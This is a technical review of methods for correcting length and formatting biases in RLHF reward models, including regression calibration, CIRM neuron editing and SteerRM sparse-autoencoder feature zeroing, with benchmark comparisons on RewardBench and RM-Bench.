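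The method also works for other countable features. When Huang and colleagues counted Markdown headers, lists and bold strings instead of characters, RewardBench scores rose by 1.81 points with local averaging and 1.86 with regression. Correcting for length and Markdown together gained 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. They suggest that the two features overlap, and that their distance measure wrongly treats the features as equally important. But local averaging lowered the score of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, a DPO-trained model used as an implicit reward model, from 71.5 to 49.9.

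### Quality that comes with length

The first assumption, that true quality doesn't vary with length, matters most. Suppose it is false, and let g(ℓ) be the average of r\* among answers of length ℓ. The average reward at that length is then g(ℓ) + b(ℓ). Subtracting it from an answer's reward gives

r\*(x) + b(ℓ) − [g(ℓ) + b(ℓ)] = r\*(x) − g(ℓ)

The correction removes the bonus b, as intended, but it also removes g. For two answers of lengths ℓ1 and ℓ2, the corrected margin is the true margin minus the difference g(ℓ1) − g(ℓ2). If longer answers tend to be better, the correction penalises every long answer relative to shorter ones because long answers are better on average.

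The toy reward model, which gives 2 points for correctness and 0.01 per word, shows how large this error can be. Calibration subtracts its average scores, which were 5.6 points for 400-word answers and 1.8 for 100-word answers. A correct long answer ends with 6.0 − 5.6 = 0.4 points and a correct short one with 3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2, so the 3.0-point bonus for the extra 300 words becomes a 0.8-point penalty. Setting γ to 3.0/3.8, or about 0.79, would remove exactly the length bonus, but nobody could work out that value from the scores and lengths alone.

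Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for particular sets of prompts, for example if every prompt asks for a concise answer. They suggest that users who know how quality and length are related adjust γ to compensate. The best value then depends on the data as well as the reward model. It is above 1 for RewardBench, because the better answers there tend to be shorter, and below 1 for the toy dataset.

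Some recent reward models seem to give longer answers higher rewards on average, even though lengthening an answer lowers its reward. Fein and colleagues had a language model rewrite solutions to school mathematics problems at two to three times their length while keeping the answer. The Allen Institute for AI's 8-billion-parameter reward model preferred the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was the concise one, but only 56.2% when it was the verbose one. On RewardBench 2, the same model's rewards correlated with length at 0.37. A regression fitted to that data would lower the rewards of long answers, even though the model already seems to undervalue wordy ones. The two datasets contain different kinds of answers, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it fits the earlier finding from rewritten answers that correlation overstates the effect of length.

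### Debiasing or over-correction?

RM-Bench is a better test than RewardBench because it includes every right answer in both plain and rich style. Shinoda and colleagues applied both corrections to FsfairX and to GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | none | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| GRM | length penalty | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
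| GRM | regression | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 68.89 |
| FsfairX | none | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| FsfairX | length penalty | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| FsfairX | regression | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 |

Regression brings GRM's three scores to within 3.3 points of each other, as a successful correction should. So for GRM, Shinoda and colleagues judge the correction too harshly when they count the lower Easy score as a performance trade-off and suggest that existing methods penalise length more than necessary.

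They are right about FsfairX, because regression over-corrects and leaves Hard accuracy 20 points above Easy. If the gap between the splits shrank in proportion to γ, a γ of about 0.65 would have closed it, which is less than half the value that worked best on RewardBench.

The same difference appears when the two models label preference data. Shinoda and colleagues had each model pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. FsfairX's best answer was longer than its worst in 63% of pairs before regression and 42% after it, while GRM's figure fell only from 55% to 53%. The length penalty lowered GRM's figure to 26%, although it had hardly changed GRM's results on RM-Bench. This may be because the five answers, all from one language model, differ so little in reward that a small deduction changes which ones GRM picks.

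Even equal scores on the three splits wouldn't guarantee that a correction helps in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can guarantee this, even if the evaluators know every answer's true quality. The proof constructs four starting policies for which one corrected reward model has identical benchmark results. Training on the corrected reward improves true quality for two of these policies and lowers it for the other two. A large gap between Easy and Hard does still show that a correction has missed its target.

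### Answers to the same prompt

Training and best-of-N use a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt. The calibration method that Huang and colleagues describe pools answers to all prompts, which can create a length bias where none existed. Suppose a factual question has answers of 100 and 200 characters that both score 1.0, and a request for an explanation has answers of 1,000 and 1,100 characters that both score 3.0. Length makes no difference within either prompt. But a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.22 per 100 characters, and subtracting it leaves the longer answer with the lower score for both prompts. The general level of rewards for a prompt has no meaning in the Bradley-Terry model, but differences in that level between prompts change the pooled regression's estimate of the effect of length.

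Lamparth and colleagues looked for this problem in five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, regression reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the answers. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four state-of-the-art models all ended with negative correlations, three of them further from zero than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models ended with positive correlations, which were larger than before in the same four models. A reward model can therefore have a near-zero pooled correlation and still be biased when scoring answers to the same prompt, which are the comparisons that matter. The direction of that bias may vary with the type of prompt.

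Subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting would fix the four-answer example, since no trend would remain. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting results for a correction that, like this one, is unaffected by adding a constant to every reward for a prompt. Subtracting the averages would still remove from the scores any differences in quality that correlate with length among answers to the same prompt.

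Fitting a more accurate curve doesn't solve that problem either. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises methods that assume a linear relation between length and reward, and uses a small model to learn the shape of the curve. This helps when, for instance, the bonus levels off for long answers, but a curve can match the average reward perfectly and still contain both g and b.

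### Separating the two with correctness labels

Someone who knows which answers are correct can measure the effect of length by comparing answers of equal quality. In the toy model, correct answers score 6.0 at 400 words and 3.0 at 100 words, and wrong answers score 4.0 and 1.0. The difference is 3.0 points in both groups, which is exactly the effect of length.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, do this with a critic, the network that PPO trains alongside the policy to predict its eventual reward. They trained one on mathematics problems with checkable answers, froze it, and used its prediction as the reward for further training. Its score has the same kind of problem as a preference model's, but it favors shorter answers instead of longer ones. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Accuracy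 fell by a similar amount, from 0.92 to 0.14, so a regression on length alone would have removed much of the score's information about correctness. Yet among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones still scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43.

Li and colleagues divided 512 labelled answers into ten groups by length and estimated an offset for each group by comparing correct answers with each other and incorrect answers with each other. Subtracting these offsets preserves the gap between correct and incorrect answers. The probability that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one fell slightly, from 0.959 to 0.941.

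The correction was incomplete even with labels. The correlation between score and length moved from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct answers, and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. Length had a different effect in the two groups, so one set of offsets corrected too little for correct answers and too much for incorrect ones. Because a policy could exploit the remaining correlation, Li and colleagues replaced the corrected score with a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it.

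This is practical for mathematics because a program can produce the labels by checking the final answer. For open-ended questions, people would have to rate a sample of answers without being influenced by length. Otherwise, the comparison within each quality level would carry over the raters' preference for long answers.

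## Can a bias be removed by holding a few neurons fixed?

Score calibration treats all reward correlated with length the same way, so it can't distinguish a long answer's padding from its merits. Editing the network itself might make this distinction if different neurons respond to padding and merits. Shinoda and colleagues based their method, CIRM, on this idea. It finds neurons whose activity follows a spurious feature and holds them at a constant value whenever the reward model scores an answer.

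The method has some practical advantages over calibration. It scores each answer separately, so it doesn't need a pool of other answers to fit a curve. Fixing a neuron also removes its influence in either direction, so unlike a length penalty, the edit doesn't assume that the model prefers long answers. The paper, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, claims that CIRM reduces sensitivity to several kinds of spurious feature without the performance trade-offs of earlier methods, but its tables show a small effect on one of the two reward models tested and almost none on the other.

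### Choosing the neurons

A neuron here is one number in the output of one of the network's components. The smaller reward model, GRM, has about 1.2 million of them and FsfairX has about 2.2 million. CIRM chooses which to edit as follows:

1. Measure five features of each answer: its length, its number of paragraphs, its word overlap with the prompt, and its numbers of exclamation marks and bold strings.
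2. Run the reward model on 500 items from RewardBench and compute Spearman's rank correlation between every neuron's activation and every feature.
3. For each feature, select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest, meaning the most negative.
4. When scoring a new answer, replace the activation of each selected neuron with its median.

Spearman's correlation compares ranks instead of raw values, so it detects any relation that steadily rises or falls, even a curved one. Suppose five answers have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 900 words, and a neuron's activations on them are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The rankings differ only in that the second and third answers swap places, which gives a correlation of 0.9. If the neuron adds twice its activation to the reward, the longest answer gets 1.2 points from it and the shortest gets 0.2. Holding the neuron at its median of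 0.3 gives every answer 0.6 points, which removes the longest answer's one-point advantage over the shortest.

The recipe adapts earlier work on multilingual models. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to text in one language. They ranked neurons by how well their activations distinguished, say, German from five other languages, and took 1,000 from each end of the ranking. They then fixed these neurons at their median values for German text and let the model write without a prompt. In XGLM, a 564-million-parameter model, the average share of texts in the chosen language rose from 9.3% to 88.3%. Editing only the top 1,000 neurons gave 80.3% and only the bottom 1,000 gave 38.5%, which is why they used both ends.

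Shinoda and colleagues let k differ between features. With seven candidate values for each of five features, there were 16,807 (7⁵) possible settings, and an automated search tried 100 of them, or 0.6%. For GRM, the search selected 5,000 neurons from each end for length, 5,000 for paragraphs, 500 for overlap, 200 for exclamation marks and 50 for bold type. That makes 21,500 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. For FsfairX, the numbers were 500, 100, 100, 50 and 200 in the same order, making 1,900 neurons, or 0.085%. These totals count a neuron twice if it appears on two lists, which is likely for closely related features such as length and paragraphs.

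The paper also tested whether all five features were necessary by leaving out one at a time and training language models on the resulting labels. No single omission improved results on all three of its measures.

### What the fixed neurons are supposed to carry

Shinoda and colleagues treat the ordinary difference between two answers' rewards as a total effect. When the selected neurons (the mediator) are held at their medians (m\*), the difference between the rewards is a controlled direct effect. Differences between the answers can still affect the reward by other routes, but not through these neurons.

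This is true by construction for any set of neurons. The edited difference excludes the whole effect of length and nothing else if the selected neurons carry the entire length signal and no other signal. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that their causal graph is simple and that the method may work less well when a bias is spread widely through the network or bypasses the mediator.

Neurons chosen because they correlate with length may also carry other information. RewardBench mixes chat, safety questions, mathematics and code, and answers differ in length between these tasks. A neuron that responds to refusals will correlate negatively with length if refusals are short, and a neuron that responds to program code may correlate with length for a similar reason. Fixing either would remove information that the reward model needs. Pooling answers to different prompts causes the same problem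 when a regression estimates the length bonus.

Code also makes some of the features ambiguous. In Lambert and colleagues' benchmark, 984 of the 2,985 prompts are coding problems, 164 in each of six programming languages. Two asterisks mark bold type in Markdown but are the power operator in Python, an exclamation mark means "not" in several languages, and blank lines separate parts of a program as well as paragraphs. Unless the counting rules exclude code, some neurons that correlate with "bold type" or "exclamation marks" will respond to program syntax.

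A high correlation also doesn't ensure that the neurons carry the whole signal. This is a bigger problem for CIRM than for the language experiment it borrows from, because one sufficiently strong route is enough to make a model write German, but an edit has to block every route to stop a reward model from responding to length. Neurons outside the list may hold the same information. For example, the position of an answer's last token reveals roughly how long the answer is.

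Even the language experiment worked less well in a larger model. Kojima and colleagues edited 2,000 neurons in each model, which was about 0.9% of the total in XGLM and 0.15% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In Llama 2, the average share of texts in the chosen language rose only from 14.5% to 35.7%. Size may not be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 had also seen little text in most of these languages. The result still shows that editing 0.15% of neurons can have a visible effect, so CIRM's 0.085% in FsfairX isn't too small in principle.

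### Early layers

Shinoda and colleagues plotted the layers of the 500 neurons most positively and the 500 most negatively correlated with each feature. In both reward models, most of these neurons were in early layers. They conclude that the models capture spurious features through shallow processing of the text rather than deeper processing of its meaning. The exception was word overlap in FsfairX, which they tentatively attribute to summarisation data in that model's training set, since summaries reuse words from the prompt.

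The type of component also varied by feature. Most of the length neurons were in query projections, which help determine what information each token receives from earlier tokens. Neurons for the other features were often in the up and gate projections, which are in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The difference between length and bold type is plausible, because a pair of asterisks is visible in a single token, while length is a property of the whole answer.

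*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that formatting signals appear in early layers. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary, to look for these signals in reward models built on Llama 3.1. Most of the 100 strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3. But the search covered only layers 0 to 9 of 32, because the autoencoders reconstructed later layers poorly, so there could be other formatting signals there.

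These plots show where a feature is easy to read from the activations, which may not be where it affects the reward. In one pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, Nadaf found that the last three feed-forward components of Skywork-Reward contributed most to the score, but swapping their activations between the two answers had almost no effect. Swapping those of the first feed-forward component changed the reward by about 30 points. In a pair that differed in correctness, attention components in layers 9, 11 and 14 had the largest effects. Nadaf ran these swaps on only one pair per quality in each model, rather than on all of the roughly 695 pairs in his other experiments, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

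The large effect of the first layer is expected, since swapping its output replaces much of the information about which words the answer contains. Everything later in the network depends on the early layers, so an edit there can change the reward a great deal without being specific to the bias. Later layers may also recover the feature from unedited neurons, because the asterisks are still in the text.

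### A change of one or two comparisons

The clearest test on RewardBench uses pairs in which the shorter answer is better, so a preference for length causes mistakes. With FsfairX, CIRM raised accuracy on these pairs from 77.93% to 78.02%, while the regression that Huang and colleagues developed raised it to 85.95%. Overall accuracy rose from 86.68% to 86.80% with CIRM and to 90.08% with the regression.

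Setting aside 500 of RewardBench's pairs for tuning leaves at most 2,485. An increase of 0.09 percentage points on any subset of these is one or two comparisons. If the overall figure weights every pair equally, its increase of 0.12 points is about three comparisons.

RewardBench favours short answers and regression over-corrects FsfairX, so regression's larger gain doesn't prove that it debiases better. But CIRM is supposed to correct mistakes on exactly these pairs, and FsfairX still got 22% of them wrong after the edit.

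GRM changed more. Its RM-Bench accuracy rose from 45.68% to 47.59% on Hard and fell from 86.68% to 86.18% on Easy. The authors see no performance trade-off because the gain on Hard was larger than the loss on Easy.

This is an improvement, but a full correction would have lowered the Easy score by about 15 points and raised the Hard score by about 26, bringing both to the Normal level of 71.47%. The table shows how much of the gap between the two splits each method closed on GRM.

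| Correction to GRM | Easy | Hard | Gap | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.68 | 45.68 | 41.00 | – |
| CIRM | 86.18 | 47.59 | 38.59 | 6% |
| length penalty | 84.00 | 51.25 | 32.75 | 20% |
| regression | 69.52 | 66.96 | 2.56 | 94% |

If the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the bonus for rich style, CIRM removed about 6% of that bonus. The fixed deduction per character removed about three times as much, although it doesn't account for formatting.

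The stable Easy score is therefore weak evidence of precision, since leaving the reward model unedited would also avoid a trade-off.

Of the three methods, CIRM gains the most on Hard for each point lost on Easy, at 3.8 points against 2.1 for the length penalty and 1.2 for regression. Part of this advantage may come from the small size of its correction. GRM is right on fewer than half of the Hard comparisons, so many of them are probably close enough for a small change in the scores to reverse, while most of its correct Easy judgments have wider margins. A larger correction starts to reverse those too. A fairer comparison would tune a length penalty to gain the same 1.9 points on Hard as CIRM. If that penalty lost noticeably more than half a point on Easy, that would show that the neuron edit has some precision.

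These gains are harder to convert into numbers of comparisons than those on RewardBench. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), another paper on debiasing reward models, explains that the official scoring code computes accuracy separately for chat, code, mathematics and safety, then averages the four. A single comparison therefore counts for more in a domain with fewer prompts.

### Which answers the edited models prefer

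Shinoda and colleagues also examined the preference data that the reward models produced by picking the best and worst of five answers. For each feature, they calculated how often the chosen answer had more of it than the rejected one, leaving out ties.

| Feature | Neurons edited in GRM | GRM before → after (%) | Neurons edited in FsfairX | FsfairX before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10,000 | 54.85 → 51.71 | 1,000 | 63.19 → 63.35 |
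| Paragraphs | 10,000 | 55.88 → 52.14 | 200 | 57.44 → 57.75 |
| Word overlap | 1,000 | 55.51 → 55.99 | 200 | 54.56 → 54.24 |
| Exclamation marks | 400 | 67.61 → 61.90 | 100 | 51.95 → 53.02 |
| Bold type | 100 | 65.25 → 64.97 | 400 | 67.13 → 68.27 |

On GRM, the edit lowered the shares for length, paragraphs and exclamation marks by three to six points. The share for bold type barely changed. The paper describes the reduction on GRM as consistent, but the share for word overlap rose by half a point.

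On FsfairX, four of the five shares rose. The changes were small, but a successful edit should have lowered the shares. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that the shares didn't change significantly and suggest that they edited too few neurons.

That is a sensible explanation, but the number of neurons can't be all that matters. In GRM, the share for exclamation marks fell the most, though only 400 neurons were selected for them, while the share for overlap didn't fall at all, even with 1,000 selected. The edits also act together, so fixing 10,000 length neurons may change how the model responds to exclamation marks, because longer answers have more room for them. The table doesn't show which list of neurons produced which change.

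Corrections for length alone sometimes reduced the other features more than CIRM did. For FsfairX, regression on length lowered the share for bold type from 67.13% to 61.25%, while using CIRM to edit 400 neurons chosen for bold type raised it to 68.27%. For GRM, the length penalty lowered the exclamation-mark share to 59.02%, slightly below CIRM's 61.90%. However, CIRM avoided the large distortion on length that the penalty caused in GRM.

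The ideal shares are hard to know, because a perfect judge would choose richer answers more than half the time if they are better on average. Shinoda and colleagues ran the same test on INF, a much stronger reward model with 70 billion parameters. It chose the longer answer in 50.75% of pairs, but the one with more bold type in 66.79%. INF may have a formatting bias of its own, or bold type may accompany better answers in this dataset. A lower share therefore isn't automatically better, and the shares are most useful for detecting whether an edit had any effect.

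### Precision or a very small edit?

A precise edit would have made FsfairX less responsive to length and formatting without changing how it scores content. Overall accuracy barely changed, which is consistent with a precise edit. But accuracy on pairs with a shorter correct answer and the shares in the labelled data also barely changed, and a precise edit should have shifted them. The lack of a trade-off on FsfairX is therefore better explained by the edit's weakness than by its precision.

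The search may have chosen a weak edit because holding more neurons fixed made FsfairX less accurate on the tuning items, and the search scored settings on accuracy. The trade-off would then still exist, but it would have affected the choice of settings instead of appearing in the results. The search may also have missed a better setting, since it tried only 0.6% of them.

Increasing the number of edited neurons step by step, and recording accuracy and bias at each step, could distinguish these explanations. Editing 21,500 neurons in FsfairX, as in GRM, would still affect less than 1% of the total. If bias fell while accuracy held, the published edit was too small. If accuracy fell first, the neurons that correlate with the spurious features must also carry information that accuracy depends on. Sun and colleagues report that suppressing raw activation differences severely degrades a reward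 model's performance because its activations mix many signals. Their result is a reason for caution but not a direct test, because their comparison didn't use CIRM's medians.

A second control would hold constant the same number of neurons, chosen at random from the same layers. GRM's labels changed by several points when CIRM held 21,500 neurons constant, and some of that change might come from disturbing the network at all, regardless of which neurons were chosen. If holding random neurons constant left the shares for length and paragraphs unchanged, that would strengthen the case that CIRM had found the right ones.

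### Tuning on part of the test benchmark

The 500 items used to choose the neurons and their numbers came from RewardBench, and the remaining items formed the test, so the tuning and test items came from the same sources. The overlap is especially close in the coding section, which contains the same 164 problems in six programming languages. If the 500 items were a random sample, about 60% of the coding items left for testing would have a version in another language among the tuning items.

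RM-Bench is a more independent test, but not a completely separate one, because Liu and colleagues took coding problems from HumanEvalPack and mathematics problems from MATH, which are also sources for RewardBench. The answers and styles are different, however, and CIRM tunes only five numbers, so it can't memorise solutions. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting. This risk matters less because the gains are small even on the benchmark that supplied the tuning items.

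A more serious consequence of tuning on RewardBench may be that the chosen neurons work for its mixture of tasks but not for ordinary conversations. RewardBench 2 would be a useful test because its prompts come from real users. Malik and colleagues also selected those prompts to be independent of the benchmarks developers use to test trained language models. CIRM's published evaluation of reward models used only the original RewardBench and RM-Bench.

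CIRM also needs someone to name and measure each feature in advance. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that CIRM might reduce biases outside their list, because a language model trained with it used fewer unnecessary lists in one example, but one example is too little to establish a general effect. Some newly discovered biases would be hard to add to the procedure. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models favour answers resembling the writing style of particular language models, which can't be measured with a simple count like the number of asterisks.

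Both edited reward models, FsfairX (built on Llama 3) and GRM (built on Gemma 2), are from an earlier generation. The results do not show how the method would work on newer reward models, which may penalise length or respond to different features. The appendix gives the number of neurons selected for each feature and links to the reward models and benchmarks, which would make it easier to repeat the experiment with larger edits and on newer models.

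## Can sparse features separate formatting from content?

Holding a neuron at its median removes everything the neuron carries, and one neuron often carries several things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. An edit meant for one would disturb the other three. SteerRM (Sun et al., March 2026) edits the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. On RM-Bench, it removes a larger share of the bias towards rich style than CIRM did, and lowers the Normal score by about one point. But the paper has no control to show how much of the change comes from removing the features.

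### Why one neuron carries several meanings

The usual explanation is superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this in small networks, including one that must fit five features into two dimensions.

Suppose such a network gives each feature its own direction in the plane, 72 degrees from the next. The first neuron, which is the horizontal coordinate, then changes with all five features, by 1 for the first, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Later layers can still tell the features apart by projecting the hidden state onto each direction. If only the first feature is active, the projections are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, and a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right one. But if the first and third are active together, the hidden state is the same as if the second feature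 were active alone at a strength of 0.62. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

Superposition may not fully explain why neurons mix features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that mixing can occur even in a network with enough neurons for every feature, because the feature directions need not line up with individual neurons. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Under either explanation, the natural thing to edit is a direction that spans many neurons.

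A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. It rewrites a hidden state h as a list of feature activations f, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most activations at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is that feature's strength. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would turn the two coordinates into five activations, with only the first nonzero.

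For the Llama models, SteerRM uses public autoencoders from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), trained on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed ordinary text. The 256 autoencoders cover four places in each of the model's 32 layers, at two sizes. The larger size describes a hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 131,072 features.

Researchers had already used such features to correct classifiers. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that zeroing 50 features tied to a spurious signal made a biased classifier more accurate on the attribute it was supposed to detect. SteerRM applies a similar idea to reward models.

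### How SteerRM chooses its features

1. A language model writes questions with answers in Markdown, and then strips the markup from each answer without changing the wording. Sun and colleagues started with 1,000 pairs and kept 500 after filtering, 125 each for code, mathematics, reasoning and chat.
2. The reward model processes both versions of each answer, and the autoencoders record the activation of every feature in layers 0 to 9.
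3. Each feature gets a score based on how its activation differs between the two versions. The score favours features whose difference is large on average and stable from pair to pair.
4. The ten features with the highest scores, out of about 1.3 million, make up the edit.
5. When the reward model scores a new answer, SteerRM encodes the hidden state at the layers containing those features, sets the ten activations to zero, and passes the decoded result on to the next layer.

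Stability across pairs matters because a single pair can produce a large average difference. A feature whose activation rises by 2 in each of four pairs has the same average difference as one that rises by 8 in one pair and by 0 in the other three, but only the first looks like a detector of Markdown.

SteerRM differs from CIRM mainly in its use of pairs. Shinoda and colleagues looked for correlations across 500 unpaired items, which can pick out neurons that respond to program code instead of bold type. In a SteerRM pair, both versions contain the same code, and a feature that responds to the subject of the answer has the same activation on both, so the difference is zero.

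The plain and formatted versions don't match perfectly in content. In Sun and colleagues' example about planning a birthday party, the plain version loses the heading "Planning Tips" along with its markup. This is a small change in content, but if it happens often, the score will include the lost text as part of formatting.

Some of the selected features respond to more than presentation. One in layer 0 detects double asterisks anywhere, and another in layer 3 responds to the asterisks and hyphens that mark comments in program code. Zeroing these features could have made the models worse at scoring code, but accuracy on RM-Bench's code section rose by 1.3 points on average and fell in only one of six models.

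Selecting sparse features by correlation works less well. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on preference pairs and matched each attribute, such as length or confidence, with the feature that correlated best with it. On new pairs, the correlation averaged only 0.26. Training the autoencoder with measured attributes and controlled rewrites as extra signals raised the average to 0.55.

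A feature that detects an attribute well may still point in the wrong direction for an edit. BiasReducer changes only the reward model's final layer. Removing its features' decoder directions from that layer improved accuracy by about half a point on each of three benchmarks, while using the directions in which the hidden state varied with those features improved it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. This result doesn't directly apply to SteerRM, which removes decoder directions in early layers, whose output the rest of the network still processes.

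### What changed on RM-Bench

Sun and colleagues tested SteerRM on six reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy the edit removed.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 34% |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 35% |
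| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 43% |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 22% |
| Ins-RM | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 21% |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 27% |

Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, with gains from 3.4 to 10.3, and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1, as expected if the edit removes part of a bonus for rich style. Normal accuracy fell in all six models, by 1.0 point on average, so the edit probably makes them slightly worse at judging content, although the paper describes Normal accuracy as stable. Subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states, without an autoencoder, did far more damage.

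The edit left about 70% of the gap in place, but some of what remained came from answer length, which the edit did not target. *Patterning in Practice* lists three comparisons for each split: a concise answer against a detailed one, both in plain text; a detailed plain answer against a Markdown version; and a concise answer against a detailed one with Markdown. Removing only the effect of formatting would not change the first comparison and would only partly correct the third. If length and Markdown earned equal bonuses, roughly half of the gap would come from length. Accuracy for each comparison would show how much of the formatting bonus SteerRM removed, but the paper reports only the averages.

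The method also works outside the Llama family. On a 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2, with a public set of autoencoders for that model, it raised Hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8%. Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, and Normal accuracy stayed at about 68%. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank by 21%, compared with 6% for CIRM on a closely related model.

Sun and colleagues also ran a smaller test of politeness, using 200 plain-text pairs in mathematics and code. They had a language model add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers, and Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, or nine fewer correct comparisons. They then built pairs that differed only in politeness, selected features in the same way and zeroed them. This raised accuracy to 66.0%, or ten more correct comparisons.

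This evidence is encouraging but limited. The paper doesn't report the edited model's accuracy on the original pairs, so some of the recovery could have another cause. Also, because only wrong answers had polite phrases added, a model that had started to penalise politeness would have done just as well.

### Do the features transfer between models?

Reward models built on the same base model can share a dictionary, so features found in one can be zeroed in another. Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had found in Skywork and removed them from the other five models.

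| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 87.8 → 75.9 | 73.4 → 70.0 | 47.5 → 56.1 | 69.5 → 67.3 |
| URM | 83.9 → 72.7 | 73.7 → 72.6 | 53.7 → 67.9 | 70.5 → 71.1 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 72.4 | 73.3 → 70.1 | 51.0 → 52.3 | 69.9 → 64.9 |
| Ins-RM | 90.7 → 75.9 | 75.8 → 75.7 | 43.8 → 52.0 | 70.1 → 67.9 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 | 66.5 → 60.0 |

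Hard accuracy rose in every model, which the paper calls consistent transfer. URM's results support that description, since its three scores ended within 4.8 points of each other and Normal fell by only 1.1. Skywork's features corrected URM better than URM's own features had, but URM's developers had fine-tuned it from the same Skywork reward model.

Tulu has the largest gain on Hard and the worst result overall. Its Hard accuracy ended 8 points above its Easy accuracy, so a preference for rich style had become a penalty. Its Normal accuracy also fell by 10.4 points. Removing a bonus for style shouldn't affect Normal much, so this drop suggests that the edit removed something Tulu uses to score content. Sun and colleagues think Tulu relies on the same signals to evaluate clarity and structure. When the features were selected on Tulu itself, Normal accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

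Ins-RM's Easy accuracy fell to the Normal level, as it would if the model no longer rewarded style, but its Hard accuracy stayed 24 points below that. One bias of a single size can't produce both results, but two opposite biases could, for instance if the model still rewarded length but had begun to penalise Markdown. Again, the averages don't show which comparisons changed.

So the features may well have the same meaning across these models but contribute differently to the reward. Anyone reusing a published list of features would still need to test it on their own model and check Easy and Normal accuracy as well as Hard.

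### Zeroing features or rebuilding the hidden state?

SteerRM zeroes ten features and replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction. That reconstruction is never exact, so the network also loses whatever the autoencoder fails to capture at that layer.

Sun and colleagues measured the second change on its own by zeroing no features. On real user prompts, reconstruction shifted the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points. Those shifts would be harmless if they were the same for both answers in a pair, because only differences between rewards matter. The measurement is an absolute difference for single answers, so it doesn't show whether the shifts cancel.

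Neither the main results nor the appendices include the obvious control, which is to run RM-Bench with the hidden states encoded and decoded but nothing zeroed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses this kind of control. It measures the effect of suppressing a feature relative to reconstruction alone, and compares it with the effect of suppressing a random feature. The features it chose were not individually decisive.

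SteerRM's appendices contain some indirect evidence. When Sun and colleagues selected the ten features from 100 pairs instead of 500, the edited Skywork model scored 88.0% on Easy, 75.1% on Normal and 48.7% on Hard, all within 1.4 points of the unedited model. That run also passed hidden states through the autoencoders, so reconstruction by itself doesn't seem to produce the 9.2-point gain on Hard. This isn't conclusive, because the features selected from 100 pairs may lie in different layers from those selected from 500. Increasing the number of zeroed features from 5 to 50 also brought Easy and Hard accuracy closer together while Normal stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%, as one would expect if zeroing caused most of the change.

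Sun and colleagues describe the performance of the run with 100 pairs as comparable to the default, but it gained 1.4 points on Hard, while the default gained 9.2. The two runs shared six of their ten features, so most of the effect may depend on a few features that the smaller sample missed. With 50 pairs, only three of the default features remained, and Normal accuracy fell by 4.6 points.

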